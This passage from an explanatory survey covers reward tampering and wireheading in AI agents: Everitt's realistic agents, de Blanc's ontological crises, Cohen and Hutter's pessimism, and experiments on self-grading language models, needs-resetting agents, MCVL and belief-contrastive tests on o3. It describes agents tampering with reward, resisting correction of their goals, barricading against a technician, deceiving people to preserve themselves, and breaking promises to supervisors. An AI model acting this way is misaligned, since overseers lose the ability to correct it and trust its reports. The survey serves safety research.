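| Ignorant | 6 | 6 | Indifferent |
| Realistic | 6 | 0.6 | Keeps its function |

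Everitt proves that, after any history, it is optimal for the hedonistic agent to replace its utility function with one that always returns 1. In the worst case, the modified agent cares only about surviving to enjoy its utility. The result holds even if the original agent foresees how its successor will behave.

The ignorant agent has no incentive either to change itself or to avoid doing so, so it may change itself by accident. Damage to its hardware counts as a change of policy. In one of the paper's examples, a Mars rover drives into a rock and damages its computer. Agents designed on the dualistic picture are typically ignorant in this sense, which is the same problem as the anvil problem.

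The realistic agent keeps its goal because it judges any new policy by its current utility function. If a new policy would sometimes act worse by that measure, keeping its own policy would have a higher value, so installing the new one could not be the best action. Any successor it chooses must therefore act as well as it would have acted itself, and the same reasoning applies to that successor's choices. The agent can still make harmless changes, such as switching to faster code that makes the same decisions. Hibbard had already proved that an agent that rewrites itself only for a strict gain will never rewrite itself, but this is also true of an ignorant agent. The newer theorem covers every optimal realistic policy, however it breaks ties.

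The theorem assumes that the agent knows what each modification would do. It also covers only changes to the agent, not to its percepts, so the robot needs both a utility that depends on the bolts and a realistic way of valuing the future.

Keeping a goal is also a disadvantage when the goal is wrong. Everitt notes that a realistic agent will resist designers who try to correct its utility function, and may modify itself to stop exploring if exploring lowers expected utility. It may also stop itself from learning what its owners want. Suppose the robot's current function is a fixed blend, 0.8 for bolts and 0.2 for nuts, and that asking the owners would replace the blend with their answer. By the current blend, collecting bolts is worth 4.8 and collecting nuts 1.2. Asking is then worth 0.9 × (0.8 × 4.8 + 0.2 × 1.2), or about 3.7, which is less than the 4.8 from collecting bolts, so the robot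 doesn't ask. Dewey's learner asked because it treated the answer as information about a goal it already had rather than as a change of goal.

### Tampering with the reward function or with its input

*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* analyzes both kinds of interference in one framework, using causal influence diagrams. These are graphs of an agent's actions, the facts they affect and the rewards that follow, with arrows for causal influence. An agent can have an incentive to influence something only if a path of arrows leads from one of its actions, through that thing, to a reward. Such a path makes the incentive possible but doesn't guarantee it.

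In a diagram of the robot, three paths are important:

$$\begin{aligned}\text{Intended work:}\quad &\text{action}\to\text{bolts}\to\text{image}\to\text{reward}\\ \text{Function tampering:}\quad &\text{action}\to\text{counting program}\to\text{reward}\\ \text{Input tampering:}\quad &\text{action}\to\text{lens}\to\text{image}\to\text{reward}\end{aligned}$$

Each remedy cuts one of the unwanted paths and leaves the first intact.

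For function tampering, the paper uses a small grid in which an agent can push rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds, but the reward function starts out paying for rocks and penalising diamonds. If the agent walks over the user's square, the user corrects the function. Two other squares let the agent change the payments itself. Different designs behave as follows:

| Design | Behaviour in the grid |
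|---|---|
| Maximises whatever reward it receives | Makes both payments positive and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its current reward function and foresees later changes | Avoids the user and collects rocks |
| Uses its current reward function and ignores later changes | Accepts the correction and collects diamonds |
| Treats the user's input as evidence about the intended function | Goes to the user as soon as possible, then collects diamonds |
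| Uses the function that would have resulted from a fixed, safe policy | Predicts the user's correction and collects diamonds |

The second design is the realistic agent. The third plans much like the ignorant agent. That way of planning looked like a mistake when the danger was accidental self-damage, but here the agent's indifference is useful because it keeps the agent from resisting the user. The paper leaves the choice between the two designs to the designer, who must decide whether it matters more for the agent to protect its reward function from accidents or to let people change it.

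In the last two designs, the agent learns the goal through a process it can't bias. It can plan for a correction before receiving it, but it may want information so much that it interrogates the user by force. An agent that learns directly from the user must also correctly model how the user's input relates to the user's wishes. If that model is wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative.

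These conclusions depend on the assumptions about the world that the diagram's missing arrows represent. One is that nobody else reacts to the agent's reward function. If other agents could read it, the robot might rewrite it to convince them that it will cooperate. Another is that the function carries no information about how the world works. Otherwise, an agent that foresees later changes might alter the function just to learn something from the user's reaction.

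To address input tampering, the paper adopts Hibbard's solution of basing the reward on the agent's beliefs about the world. In a second grid, the agent can cover parts of its view with fake diamonds. If it adds too many, the fake ones all disappear and it can see again. Because the view may clear later, keeping track of the real diamonds behind the fake ones helps a model predict future observations. A reward function can then use the real diamonds' positions as represented in the agent's beliefs.

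Defining utility on the world model could fail if the robot used a glue that nobody could ever remove and had no other way to sense the bolts. Its future percepts would no longer depend on the bolts, so a model trained only to predict percepts could leave them out without making any errors. A utility function defined on the bolts in the model might then have nothing to evaluate.

(The paper also considers a reward function that can see the agent's full list of actions. It could pay out only if the agent had followed one particular successful plan. This would prevent tampering, but a designer who knew the plan could simply program it.)

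Even a good model may change how it encodes its beliefs. It might represent 90% confidence that a bin is full as the pair (0.9, 0.1) and, after further training, as (0.1, 0.9). A reward function that still read the first number would then reward the opposite of what its designers wanted.

### Ontological crises

The problem is harder when the new model no longer contains the things that the utility function mentions. *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (de Blanc, 2011) describes an agent trained in classical physics whose goal is to keep a region at a certain temperature. Its designers defined temperature by the movement of atoms. The agent then adopts quantum physics, in which atoms are not fundamental and may not appear at all. Its model has improved, but it can no longer score a state of the world. de Blanc calls this an ontological crisis, where an ontology is the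 set of states and objects that a model uses.

His proposal is to translate the new states into the old ones. For each new state *s*, a map φ gives a probability to every old state *s′*, and the new utility is the average of the old utilities:

$$U_{\text{new}}(s)=\sum_{s'}\varphi(s'\mid s)\,U_{\text{old}}(s')$$

The agent chooses φ together with a second map from the old states back to the new ones. The maps are good if either model can replace the other. If the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates that result back, it should get nearly the same prediction as it would by using the new model directly. The two models should also predict similar observations. A search program adjusts both maps to minimize the total mismatch.

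de Blanc tested this on an agent that believes it is in a corridor with four positions. It can move left or right, it can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither, and it wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers that the corridor has five positions. In the best of ten runs, the search matched each end with the corresponding end and split the new middle position about equally between the two old inner ones. The right end therefore kept its utility of 1, and every other position had 0, as one would hope. If the agent had wanted the second position from the left, the same map would have given 1 to the second position and about 0.5 to the middle, which is a sensible guess and no more.

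The corridor is an easy case because both models have the same landmarks. Suppose the robot learns that its bin has a trapdoor through which bolts fall into a lorry. Its old model had no lorry, so comparing the structure of the two models may not settle whether a bolt in the lorry should count. The owners know whether it should, but the old utility function doesn't include that information. De Blanc calls his method ad hoc, and it requires too much computation for large models.

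Defining utility on percepts avoids the crisis, because the agent's possible percepts stay the same when its model changes. AIXI has this advantage, but its reward can be manipulated. De Blanc rejects this approach because designers care about changes in the world, and any reward signal is only a proxy for those changes.

### What reward is evidence of

Designers who can't specify the goal in the model might let the agent learn it from reward. Cohen, Hutter and Osborne (2022), in *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, argue that reward is ambiguous evidence about the goal, however much data the agent collects. If people send a large reward when they are satisfied with the world, the agent may conclude that sending the reward is what satisfied them. No observation can refute this, because every reward the agent receives was sent by somebody or something.

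In the workshop, the robot could learn either that its goal is bolts in the bin or that its goal is a high number from the camera, because both goals fit all the evidence on ordinary working days. Defining utility on the world model doesn't determine which goal it learns. The camera, the wire and the number in the computer's memory are also parts of the modelled world, so the utility function can refer to the number just as it can refer to the bolts.

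The robot could test whether the number is the goal by taping the lens. If it treats the resulting reward of 1.0 as a sign of success, it will conclude that the number was the goal. It also loses little by trying this if it can peel the tape off after one bad step.

The argument therefore needs several assumptions:

1. The agent is capable enough to form both hypotheses about its goal, and to plan with them under uncertainty.
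2. It doesn't start with a strong bias towards the goal its designers intended.
3. Testing the difference costs little under either hypothesis.
4. Its actions are varied enough for some plan to give it control of the reward.
5. It can carry out that plan even if people try to stop it.

Designers might most hope to break the second assumption, since a strong enough initial bias towards bolts would keep the robot working. But they would have to express that bias inside a learned model, which raises Hibbard's matching problem and de Blanc's crises again. The fourth assumption depends on the setting. Towards AI's *Can Reinforcement Learning Agents Learn to Game The System?*, a summary of the paper, says the assumption fails for an agent with only a few restricted actions, but that internet access could open up many complex ones. On the fifth, it compares people's chances of winning with their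 chances against AlphaGo at Go.

The researchers' popular article in The Decoder concludes that a sufficiently advanced reinforcement learner would probably be incompatible with humanity's survival. This is a much stronger claim than that the agent would wirehead, because it requires the agent to keep protecting its reward at people's expense after taking control of it. The robot that barricaded its door against the technician did this on a small scale, but only because the technician threatened its reward.

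Cohen and colleagues discuss several possible solutions and raise concerns about all of them. One is myopia, or caring only about the near future, so that a slow plan to wirehead isn't worthwhile. Others are imitating people, inferring goals from people's behaviour, avoiding risk, and quantilization, in which an agent picks at random among fairly good actions instead of taking the best one.

### Restricting actions that bias the evidence

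Everitt and Hutter had earlier proposed a way to learn from reward without gaining anything by corrupting it. Their value reinforcement learner treats reward as evidence about an unknown utility function. It has two sets of beliefs. *B*(*r* | *s*) is the probability that it will observe reward *r* in state *s*, including any effect of tampering. *C*(*u*) is the probability that *u* is the true utility function. The second set also implies a probability for each reward, on the assumption that rewards are honest:

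$$C(r\mid s)=\sum_{u\,:\,u(s)=r}C(u)$$

Learning a utility function from reward does not by itself prevent wireheading. If the agent gets reward *r* in state *s*, only the utility functions with *u*(*s*) = *r* remain possible, so it expects a utility of exactly *r*. It therefore values plans the same way an ordinary reward maximiser does, and it wireheads.

The paper gives the example of a chess-playing agent that is unsure what winning means. The agent assigns probability 2/3 to a utility function that scores a certain position as a loss, at −1, and 1/3 to one that scores it as +1. Both score a neutral position as 0. The agent can choose evidence that supports an easier goal by moving to the disputed position and fixing its reward sensor at 1. Only the less likely function is consistent with a reward of 1 there, so the agent would become certain of that function and value the plan at 1.

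Everitt and Hutter therefore allow the agent only actions that preserve consistency. For every state *s* that an action might lead to, and for every reward *r*, the two sets of beliefs must agree:

$$B(r\mid s)=C(r\mid s)$$

The wireheading plan fails this test, because the agent is certain that it will observe a reward of 1, while its utility functions give that reward a probability of only 1/3. If an action passes, the agent's expected beliefs about the utility function after seeing the reward equal its beliefs beforehand. The value of the action then reduces to

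$$V(a)=\sum_{s}B(s\mid a)\sum_{u}C(u)\,u(s)$$

The formula no longer contains the observed reward. Moving honestly to the disputed position has an expected value of 2/3 × (−1) + 1/3 × 1 = −1/3, so the agent prefers the neutral position.

The agent can still learn from the rewards it actually gets. Everitt and Hutter compare this to looking for milk in a fridge. Seeing the milk should change how likely one thinks it is that there is milk in the fridge, but deciding to open the door shouldn't. Holding a picture of milk in front of one's eyes while opening the door is equivalent to wireheading. The agent also scores actions by what it will believe after learning, so unlike the robot with the fixed blend, it has no reason to stop itself from learning.

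A toy simulation used 20 states, ten possible utility functions and four settings of the reward sensor, one of which always reported the maximum reward. An ordinary reward maximiser always chose that setting. The restricted agent chose only among consistent actions, and for most parameter values these actions left the sensor accurate.

Suppose the robot gives probability *q* to its goal being a high number from the camera. If it tapes the lens and stops working, it is certain to observe 1.0, but its utility functions give that reward a probability of only *q*. Unless *q* is exactly 1, the restriction forbids the tape, so the robot may not perform the experiment that would settle the ambiguity in favour of wireheading. A real agent would have to accept approximate agreement between the two probabilities, though, and the restriction would then allow the tape if *q* were close to 1. Everitt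 and Hutter don't know how sensitive their result is to such approximations, and they acknowledge that some utility functions may directly endorse self-delusion.

The theorem covers a single action followed by a single reward, and assumes that the two sets of beliefs agree whenever the sensor is honest. To make them agree, the designers can identify a few states in which they are sure that the agent isn't deluded, and derive *C* from *B* there. This is easier than listing every possible form of tampering, but the designers must still supply the pool of utility functions. The theorem shows only that the agent has no incentive to wirehead. The agent might still wirehead by accident, or somebody else might interfere with its sensor.

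### Planning for the worst case

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, keep ordinary reward and change how the agent handles uncertainty. Their agent ranks its world models by probability and takes them from the top until together they cover more than a fraction β of its belief. It then chooses the policy whose worst result among those models is best:

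$$\pi^{\beta}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\nu\in\mathcal{M}^{\beta}}V_{\nu}^{\pi}$$

Here ℳ^β is the set of models it has taken from the top, and *V* is the expected reward of policy π in model ν.

After the poster slipped, the robot gave a probability of 0.91 to Image and 0.09 to Bin. With β at 0.95, it has to consider both. Taping the lens is worth 10 under Image and 0 under Bin, so its worst case is 0. Honest work is worth 6 under both, so the robot keeps working. An agent that maximised expected reward would have taped the lens. If the poster slipped again with the same result, the probability of Bin would fall to about 0.001 and the robot would stop considering it. It would then need a β of at least 0.999 to keep working honestly.

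The ambiguity that Cohen, Hutter and Osborne describe helps a pessimistic agent. While the robot does only ordinary work, its evidence can't refute the hypothesis that tampering earns nothing. If that hypothesis starts with enough weight relative to β, the robot keeps considering it and never performs the experiment.

The pessimistic agent explores very little, so it also has a mentor, who may be a person or a policy known to be safe. At each step the agent draws one world model and one model of the mentor at random, according to its current beliefs, and uses them to estimate how well the mentor would do. It lets the mentor act if this estimate exceeds its own worst-case value by more than a random margin, or if its worst-case value is 0. Like the Mentee agent, it does at least as well as its mentor in the limit and eventually almost never asks for help.

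The safety result is that, for any event within a chosen class of complexity, the designers can make the agent pessimistic enough that, with a probability as close to 1 as they like, it will never be the first to cause that event. They don't have to describe the event formally. If the mentor never tapes the lens or climbs into the press, a sufficiently pessimistic robot will probably never do so either. This goes further than Mentee, which maximises expected reward whenever it acts by itself.

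The theorem covers useful events as well as harmful ones, so the same caution may keep the robot from trying a better way to fill the bin. If the mentor once covers the lens to clean it, covering the lens is no longer unprecedented, and the theorem no longer protects against it. The agent also has to rank all its world models and find the best worst case among them, which is intractable in general. Cohen and Hutter can only suggest that approximations that need less computation may keep the agent cautious.

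## Experiments with learning agents that can reach their own reward

The agents described so far work out the best action from a model and a utility function. Most agents trained with reinforcement learning don't plan this way. They try actions, receive rewards and change so that well-rewarded actions become more likely. Such an agent can start to tamper with its reward even if it has no model of where the reward comes from.

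### Reinforced and foreseen tampering

As an example of reinforced tampering, suppose the workshop robot accidentally knocks the picture of a full bin over the lens. The reward jumps to 1.0, and the training algorithm makes whatever the robot has just done more likely. After some repetitions, the robot covers the lens regularly, even though it has no representation of a camera.

Suppose a robot has never touched the lens, but its world model contains the camera, the wire and the counting program. It works out that a picture over the lens would raise the count, so it goes to fetch the tape. This is foreseen tampering, which the formulas for AIXI and for Ring and Orseau's agents describe. The robot that saw the poster slip is another example, because it had not been rewarded for covering the lens but learned how the reward worked and changed its plan.

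*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) contrasts a simple agent, which may only associate reward with actions that satisfy people, with a smarter one, which realizes it could change the memory that stores its reward. The chance to do so later would give the smarter agent a reason to preserve itself and deceive people until then. If a robot can raise its reward by putting tape over its camera lens, keeping tape out of reach during training prevents that behavior from being reinforced, but a robot that foresees the effect could still use tape if it gets some later.

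The causal diagrams in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* don't show whether an agent needs causal reasoning to exploit an opportunity to tamper with its reward.

### Models that grade their own work

Africa and Ting tested their lemma that manipulation is optimal if it is always available and yields more reward than any honest action. In their main experiment, a language model answers a question and then grades its own answer between 0 and 1. In the Selfgrade condition, the grade is the reward, so the model can get the maximum reward for any answer by grading it 1.

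The experiment had two other conditions. In Control, the model gives no grade, and its reward is an external score for the answer. In Honest, the model grades itself, but the reward is still the external score. Honest and Selfgrade use the same prompts and differ only in whether the model's grade determines its reward.

Africa and Ting trained two small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on three tasks: judging whether a film review was positive, doing single-digit arithmetic, and summarising a news article in one sentence. They measured the summaries' accuracy with ROUGE, which compares the wording with a reference summary. Each run lasted 500 rounds. After each round, the training algorithm compared the reward with a running average of earlier rewards, and made the model's output more likely if the reward was above that average. For example, if the average is 0.6 and the model grades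 a bad summary at 0.9, both the bad summary and the high grade become more likely, while a good summary graded at 0.5 becomes less likely.

On the summaries, Llama's reward under Selfgrade rose to about 0.95 while its accuracy stayed near 0.05. Under Control, reward and accuracy were both about 0.20. Africa and Ting define grade inflation as the average grade minus the average accuracy. For summaries, inflation was about 0.92 under Selfgrade and 0.55 under Honest, so control over the reward added roughly 0.37. Africa and Ting attribute the inflation under Honest to overconfidence, although ROUGE may exaggerate it because even good summaries rarely match the reference closely. For film reviews, inflation was about 0.20 under Selfgrade and near zero or negative under Honest.

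Tampering didn't always replace the task. Mistral inflated its grades in arithmetic and still got about 75% of the answers right.

This is reinforced tampering, because the prompts don't indicate whether the model's grade counts, so the difference between Honest and Selfgrade must come from what the training rewarded. The lemma describes the best possible policy, and training moved the models towards it without requiring any understanding of why it earns more reward. The models also didn't have to discover anything, because every answer came with a grade.

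The experiment covers only two small models and one very simple form of manipulation. Africa and Ting warn that a more capable model might inflate its grades even when the grades don't affect its reward, for example to influence whether people deploy it. That would be foreseen tampering, and they acknowledge that their design doesn't capture it.

### Agents that can reset their own needs

Under Selfgrade, tampering was the best policy for maximizing the reward the model received. In *Satisfied, Not Solving*, Metoyer (2026) built a case in which giving up the task to tamper was a bad policy even for maximizing received reward, but the agents gave it up anyway.

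The main environment, DoorKey, is a small grid in which an agent must pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal within 640 steps. Besides a reward for reaching the goal, the agent has three needs, which it can relieve by seeing something new, picking up an object or opening a door. Each need *h* lies between 0 and 1, starts at 0.5 and grows a little at every step. The sum of their squares is the agent's drive, *D*, and the agent's reward for satisfying its needs is the fall in *D* from one step to the next. Over an episode of *T* steps, these rewards add up to

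$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}(D_t-D_{t+1})=D_0-D_T\le D_0=3\times 0.5^2=0.75$$

All the intermediate values cancel. In the tampering condition, one of the agent's seven actions sets every need to zero. Using it at the start gives the full reward of 0.75, but using it again only recovers the reward the agent lost as its needs grew. The taped lens gives a reward of 1.0 at every step.

An episode in which the agent never reaches the goal is therefore worth at most 0.75. Reaching the goal in 17 steps, the median length of the shortest solutions, adds about 0.98 to the reward from the needs. Metoyer checked 200 layouts and found a solution worth more than 0.75 for every one, at every rate of growth used in training. With the reset available, the best solutions used it once or twice and were worth at least 1.46.

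The agents learned with PPO, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm. In DoorKey, 71 of 80 training runs learned the task without the reset, but only 2 of 80 did with it. In a second environment, KeyCorridor, 20 of 20 runs learned the task without the reset and 0 of 20 with it. The table gives the DoorKey results when needs grow slowly and the training algorithm rescales its estimates of how much better each action did than expected.

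| What the agent receives | Runs that learned the task, out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Task reward only | 11 |
| Task reward and needs, no reset | 20 |
| Task reward and needs, free reset | 1 |
| The same, each reset costs 0.01 | 3 |
| The same, each reset costs 0.1 | 20 |
| The same, each reset costs 1 | 20 |

The needs helped the agent when it had to act in the world to relieve them. When it could relieve them directly, it did worse than an agent with no needs.

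The agents that failed chose among their seven actions almost at random rather than pressing the reset compulsively. Purely random choice would mean a reset on about 14% of steps. Depending on the rescaling, these agents used it on 6% or 10% of steps when needs grew slowly, and on 27% or 19% when needs grew quickly. Metoyer therefore prefers to say that PPO failed to learn the task rather than that it learned to tamper.

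The suggested explanation is that the many small rewards for relief may mask the reward for reaching the goal, which is rare while the agent still acts at random. Such an agent resets its needs about 91 times in a full episode, which keeps them low and already earns nearly all of the 0.75. The trained agents earned 93–96% of it. Metoyer did not test this explanation, but it is consistent with the effect of the penalty, since losing 0.1 per reset discourages frequent resets. Metoyer had predicted that agents would keep tampering at that penalty and that only about 3 runs in 20 would learn the task.

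PPO builds no world model, so these agents could not foresee what the reset would do. If the experiment shows tampering at all, it is the reinforced kind. Metoyer also calculated the best behaviour in a smaller grid for a planner that knows exactly how the reset works. The planner resets its needs once or twice and then reaches the goal. In this case, an agent that foresees the effects of tampering serves its designers much better than one that learns by trial and error. The theory of incentives correctly predicts the planner's behaviour but not the learner's.

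Both environments are small, and the agent could always reset with one action. Nearly all runs used the same PPO settings, including the one that encourages varied actions. That setting may matter here because the failing agents acted almost at random. The comparison with the best solutions also assumes an agent that sees the whole grid, but the trained agents saw only part of it.

### Judging an update before learning from it

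An ordinary learning agent learns from every reward it receives. Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski (2026), in *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL*, built an agent that, before learning from a reward, estimates how doing so would change it. This implements the idea behind the realistic agent, which judges any change to itself by its current utility function.

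The method is called MCVL. It adds a check to a learner that stores its experiences and trains on them repeatedly. The agent has a reward model *R*, which predicts the reward for an action, and a value function *Q*, which estimates all later reward. When it has a new experience, the procedure is as follows:

1. If the reward is close to what *R* predicted, the agent stores the experience without further checks.
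2. Otherwise, it makes two copies of itself. One trains for a fixed number of steps on the stored experiences alone, and the other on those experiences plus the new one.
3. It simulates both copies from the same starting states and scores what they do with its present *R* and *Q*, which stay fixed during the comparison.
4. It stores the new experience only if the copy that learned from it scores at least as well as the other. If not, it discards the experience and starts a new episode.

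A simulated run of *n* steps, with states *s* and actions *a*, gets the score

$$\hat G_n=\sum_{t=0}^{n-1}\gamma^t R(s_t,a_t)+\gamma^n Q(s_n,a_n)$$

Suppose the robot finds a switch that makes the counting program report a full bin. From ordinary work, its reward model has learned to predict a reward of 0.6 per step for dropping bolts and 0 for standing about. The copy that trains on the new experience learns to hold the switch down, which the current reward model scores at 0. The other copy keeps working and scores 6, so the robot discards the experience. A quicker way of carrying bolts would pass the test, because the current reward model already predicts reward for its result.

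The copies need enough training for their behaviour to change. In most of the grid experiments they trained for at least 5,000 steps. When Opryshko and colleagues compared the agent before and after a single training step, the check did not reliably prevent reward hacking. By the time a single step changed the behaviour, the value function and the reward model already favoured the hack.

The method was tested in seven simulated environments, four of them grid worlds. Three of the grid worlds come from earlier work: two from a 2017 collection called AI Safety Gridworlds, and one, with rocks and diamonds, from *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning*. An update counts as reward hacking if it raises the reward the agent receives but makes it worse at the intended task.

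| Environment and task | What pays without serving the task |
|---|---|
| Box Moving: push a box upwards | A cell that pays 5, reached by pushing the box down |
| Absent Supervisor: reach a goal without a forbidden shortcut | The shortcut, which costs nothing when the supervisor is away |
| Tomato Watering: keep tomatoes watered | A bucket that makes every cell look like a watered tomato |
| Rocks and Diamonds: collect diamonds | A switch that makes each rock pay 10 |
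| Reacher: move a robot arm to a target | Holding the arm in one small region for 15 steps, which pays 50 |
| Ant: walk forwards | Hard footfalls at speed, which upset a sensor |
| HalfCheetah: run forwards | Running fast with the front end low, which upsets a sensor |

The experiments used ten runs in each environment and compared MCVL with the same learner without the check, a policy that stopped learning after its initial training, and an "Oracle" that trained on the intended reward. The unchecked learners hacked their rewards. MCVL performed about as well as the Oracle in all seven environments, although it never received the intended reward. In a version of Box Moving where the cell that gives a reward of 5 doesn't interfere with the task, MCVL accepted every experience, so it was not simply rejecting large rewards.

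MCVL needs initial training data that contain no hacking. In the grid worlds, these data came from versions without the bucket, the switch or the other loopholes, and in the robot simulations they came from random movements that were unlikely to trigger the bonuses. Without this initial training, MCVL did no better than the unchecked learner in Box Moving, but 300 steps of it were enough for all ten runs to succeed.

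Good initial data may be most of the remedy. Opryshko and colleagues also tested an agent that froze its reward model after the initial training and learned from the model's predictions instead of the actual rewards, without any checks. It matched the Oracle in five of the seven environments. The check clearly helped in Absent Supervisor, where the frozen reward model contained errors and nine of the ten unchecked runs did worse than the worst Oracle run.

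Of the seven, Tomato Watering most resembles the taped lens. MCVL avoided the bucket only when its simulations tracked the real tomatoes. If the workshop robot simulated only camera images, its reward model would give a high score to the taped picture of a full bin. Hibbard's agent avoided this problem by defining utility on the world model, and MCVL needs the same kind of world model.

Opryshko and colleagues prove that if the agent's scores are always within ε of the true values, then accepting an experience leaves its copy at most 2ε worse at the intended task than rejecting it would. They don't prove that the scores are this accurate. If the reward model already gives a hack a high score, the hack passes the check. Losses of up to 2ε could also accumulate over many updates. In the robot simulations, the method made training take 1.8 to 4.2 times as long.

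MCVL prevents reinforced tampering by having the agent foresee the effects of its own learning. The agent doesn't predict that the switch will raise its reward, so it has to use the switch before the check can stop it from learning to do so again. This is enough protection against the switch but none against the press. The theorem about realistic agents, by contrast, concerns an agent that foresees a modification and declines to make it.

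*Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* suggests that ordinary algorithms may differ in whether they account for later changes to their reward function. Some versions of SARSA, which learns the value of the behaviour the agent actually follows, may account for these changes, while Q-learning, which learns the value of the best behaviour, may ignore them. The grid-world version of MCVL adds its forecast to a form of Q-learning.

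### Changing what a model believes about its grader

An agent's behaviour is often not enough to tell whether it tampers because tampering was reinforced or because it foresees the result. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that agents in an evaluation had tried to learn how its scorer worked. They may have foreseen that this would help them score better, but it could also have been a habit reinforced in training. A knowledge-seeking agent might do the same.

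A better test keeps an agent's history of rewards the same and changes only its beliefs about what will be rewarded. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) ran this test on intermediate versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run aimed at capabilities, without safety training. They trained two copies of each version on invented documents such as news articles and memos. In one copy's documents, the automated grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. In the other's, these preferences are swapped. The documents described only the preferences, not how AI models respond to them, so the copies had no behaviour to imitate.

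The documents have to describe a grader whose preference differs from somebody else's. If they described only the grader's preference, a model with the goal of pleasing its users might infer that the users shared it.

The models then had to choose between keeping a promise to a supervisor and breaking it to finish a coding task. A version from late in training broke the promise 87% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards finishing the task, and 9% of the time if it had read that the grader rewards honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The two copies of each version had the same history of rewards, so reinforcement of one fixed action can't explain the difference between them. More reinforcement learning seems to have made the models' choices depend more on what they had read about the grader.

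This is the closest of the four studies to foreseen tampering, but doing what a grader rewards is different from taking control of the grader. Earlier training may also have reinforced a general habit of finding out what the grader rewards and doing it, which doesn't require the model to plan using a representation of its own reward process. Højmark and colleagues limit their claims to the kinds of task they tested, most of which involved coding. A more direct test of the theory would be to take an agent that has never had the chance to tamper, teach it how its reward is computed, and see whether it tampers at the first opportunity.

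## Computations that can only be known by running them

The MCVL agent determines how an update would change its behaviour by training a copy of itself and running the copy. Access to its whole program gives it no quicker method. Any program can be given a complete description of itself, but predicting what the program will output is harder, and in some cases impossible.

### A program that contains its own text

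It may seem that no program can contain its own full text, because the copy would have to contain another copy, and so on without end. The way round this is to store the text once and use it twice. Here is an English version:

> Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Print the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction prints the instruction itself. Self-printing programs, or quines, work the same way. In 1938 the logician Stephen Kleene proved a general version, the recursion theorem. Let *F* be any program that takes a program's text and some input *y*. Then there is a program *e* such that

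$$e(y)=F(e,y)$$

for every input. Whatever *F* can do with another program's text, *e* does with its own. It can count its own lines, say, or search for proofs about itself. Demski and Garrabrant rely on quining in the five-and-ten problem, where the agent and its world refer to each other's source code.

But the agent also includes its memory, which keeps changing while the program's text stays fixed. Demski and Garrabrant note that an exact model of the world would need a self-model as big as the agent, which leaves no room for anything else. A memory of *N* bits has 2^*N* possible states. If the robot uses even one of those bits for something other than its self-model, the self-model has at most half as many states, so it can't distinguish all the robot's states.

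### A prediction that its subject can read

Suppose the designers install a predictor that takes the robot's program and situation and outputs "left" or "right". The robot's program runs the predictor on itself and its current situation, then goes the opposite way. Kleene's recursion theorem guarantees that such a program exists. If the predictor never produces an output, the robot waits forever. So whatever predictor the designers install, it fails to predict this robot.

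In 1936, Alan Turing proved that no program can determine, for every program, whether it will halt. His proof can be put in the same form. If such a program existed, one could write a second program that runs the first on the second's own code, then runs forever if the output is "halts" and halts if the output is "runs forever".

The argument works only if the robot sees the prediction before it acts. An engineer who runs a copy of the robot and doesn't tell it the result can predict it perfectly. Bob, who did the opposite of whatever anyone told him, could also be predicted by someone who kept the prediction from him. Demski and Garrabrant compare the problem to mapping an unfinished road when the builders will look at the map and deliberately build a different route.

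They also describe the opposite danger. If the robot would go left on hearing "left" and right on hearing "right", either prediction comes true once announced, so the predictor can steer the robot by choosing which one to announce. The robot's only protection is the pattern of responses that it or its designers chose beforehand.

Even an agent with no contrary habits can't predict itself by running itself. Suppose the robot makes a decision by first simulating that decision step by step. If the decision takes *t* steps, it includes a simulation of at least *t* steps and at least one more step to use the result. No finite *t* can satisfy *t* ≥ *t* + 1, so the robot never decides. Two agents that each try to predict the other by running the other's program end up in the same loop. Reflective oracles avoid this loop by giving randomised answers. To predict its own decision in time, an agent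 needs a shortcut that reaches the result without going through every step.

### Which computations have shortcuts

Many long computations have a shortcut. Adding the whole numbers from 1 to a million one at a time takes about a million steps, but the formula *n*(*n* + 1)/2 gives 500,000,500,000 almost at once.

Some computations provably have no shortcut. Let *D* be a program that takes the text of any program *p*, runs *p* on that text for up to *T* steps, and gives the opposite of *p*'s yes-or-no answer. The limit *T* grows with the length of the text. Suppose a program *q* always gives the same answers as *D* but needs far fewer than *T* steps. If we give *D* the text of *q*, it runs *q* to the end and gives the opposite answer, contradicting the assumption that they always agree. So no program can get all of *D*'s answers much faster than *D* does. This is the core of the time hierarchy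 theorem, which Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns proved in 1965.

The theorem is about a whole family of questions. Any one answer may take little computation to produce, because a program can store it. If the robot will go left tomorrow, a program that prints "left" predicts this correctly in one step, but it is hard to know today that this program is the right one.

The physicist Stephen Wolfram introduced the term "computational irreducibility" in the 1980s for processes whose outcome can be found only by doing about as much computation as the process itself. His best-known example is Rule 30, a row of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its two neighbours. In 2019 he offered a prize for settling whether there is a quick way to calculate the central cell's colour after many steps.

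The claim that a particular process is irreducible is usually a conjecture, and it can be wrong. In 1995 Simon Plouffe, working with David Bailey and Peter Borwein, found a formula that gives distant base-16 digits of π without computing all the earlier ones, which had seemed necessary. More distant digits still take more work.

An irreducible process can also be predictable in some respects. A program may take a year to run, yet one can notice without waiting that long that it always outputs 0, 1 or 2. A faster computer can also run the same computation and finish before the process does. The robot may know tonight that it will be dropping bolts tomorrow without knowing which bolt it will pick up at noon. Demski and Garrabrant give the example of driving to a new city. The driver plans the route but not every step, and trusts their later self to work out the rest.

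### Why a coherent agent learns nothing by calculating

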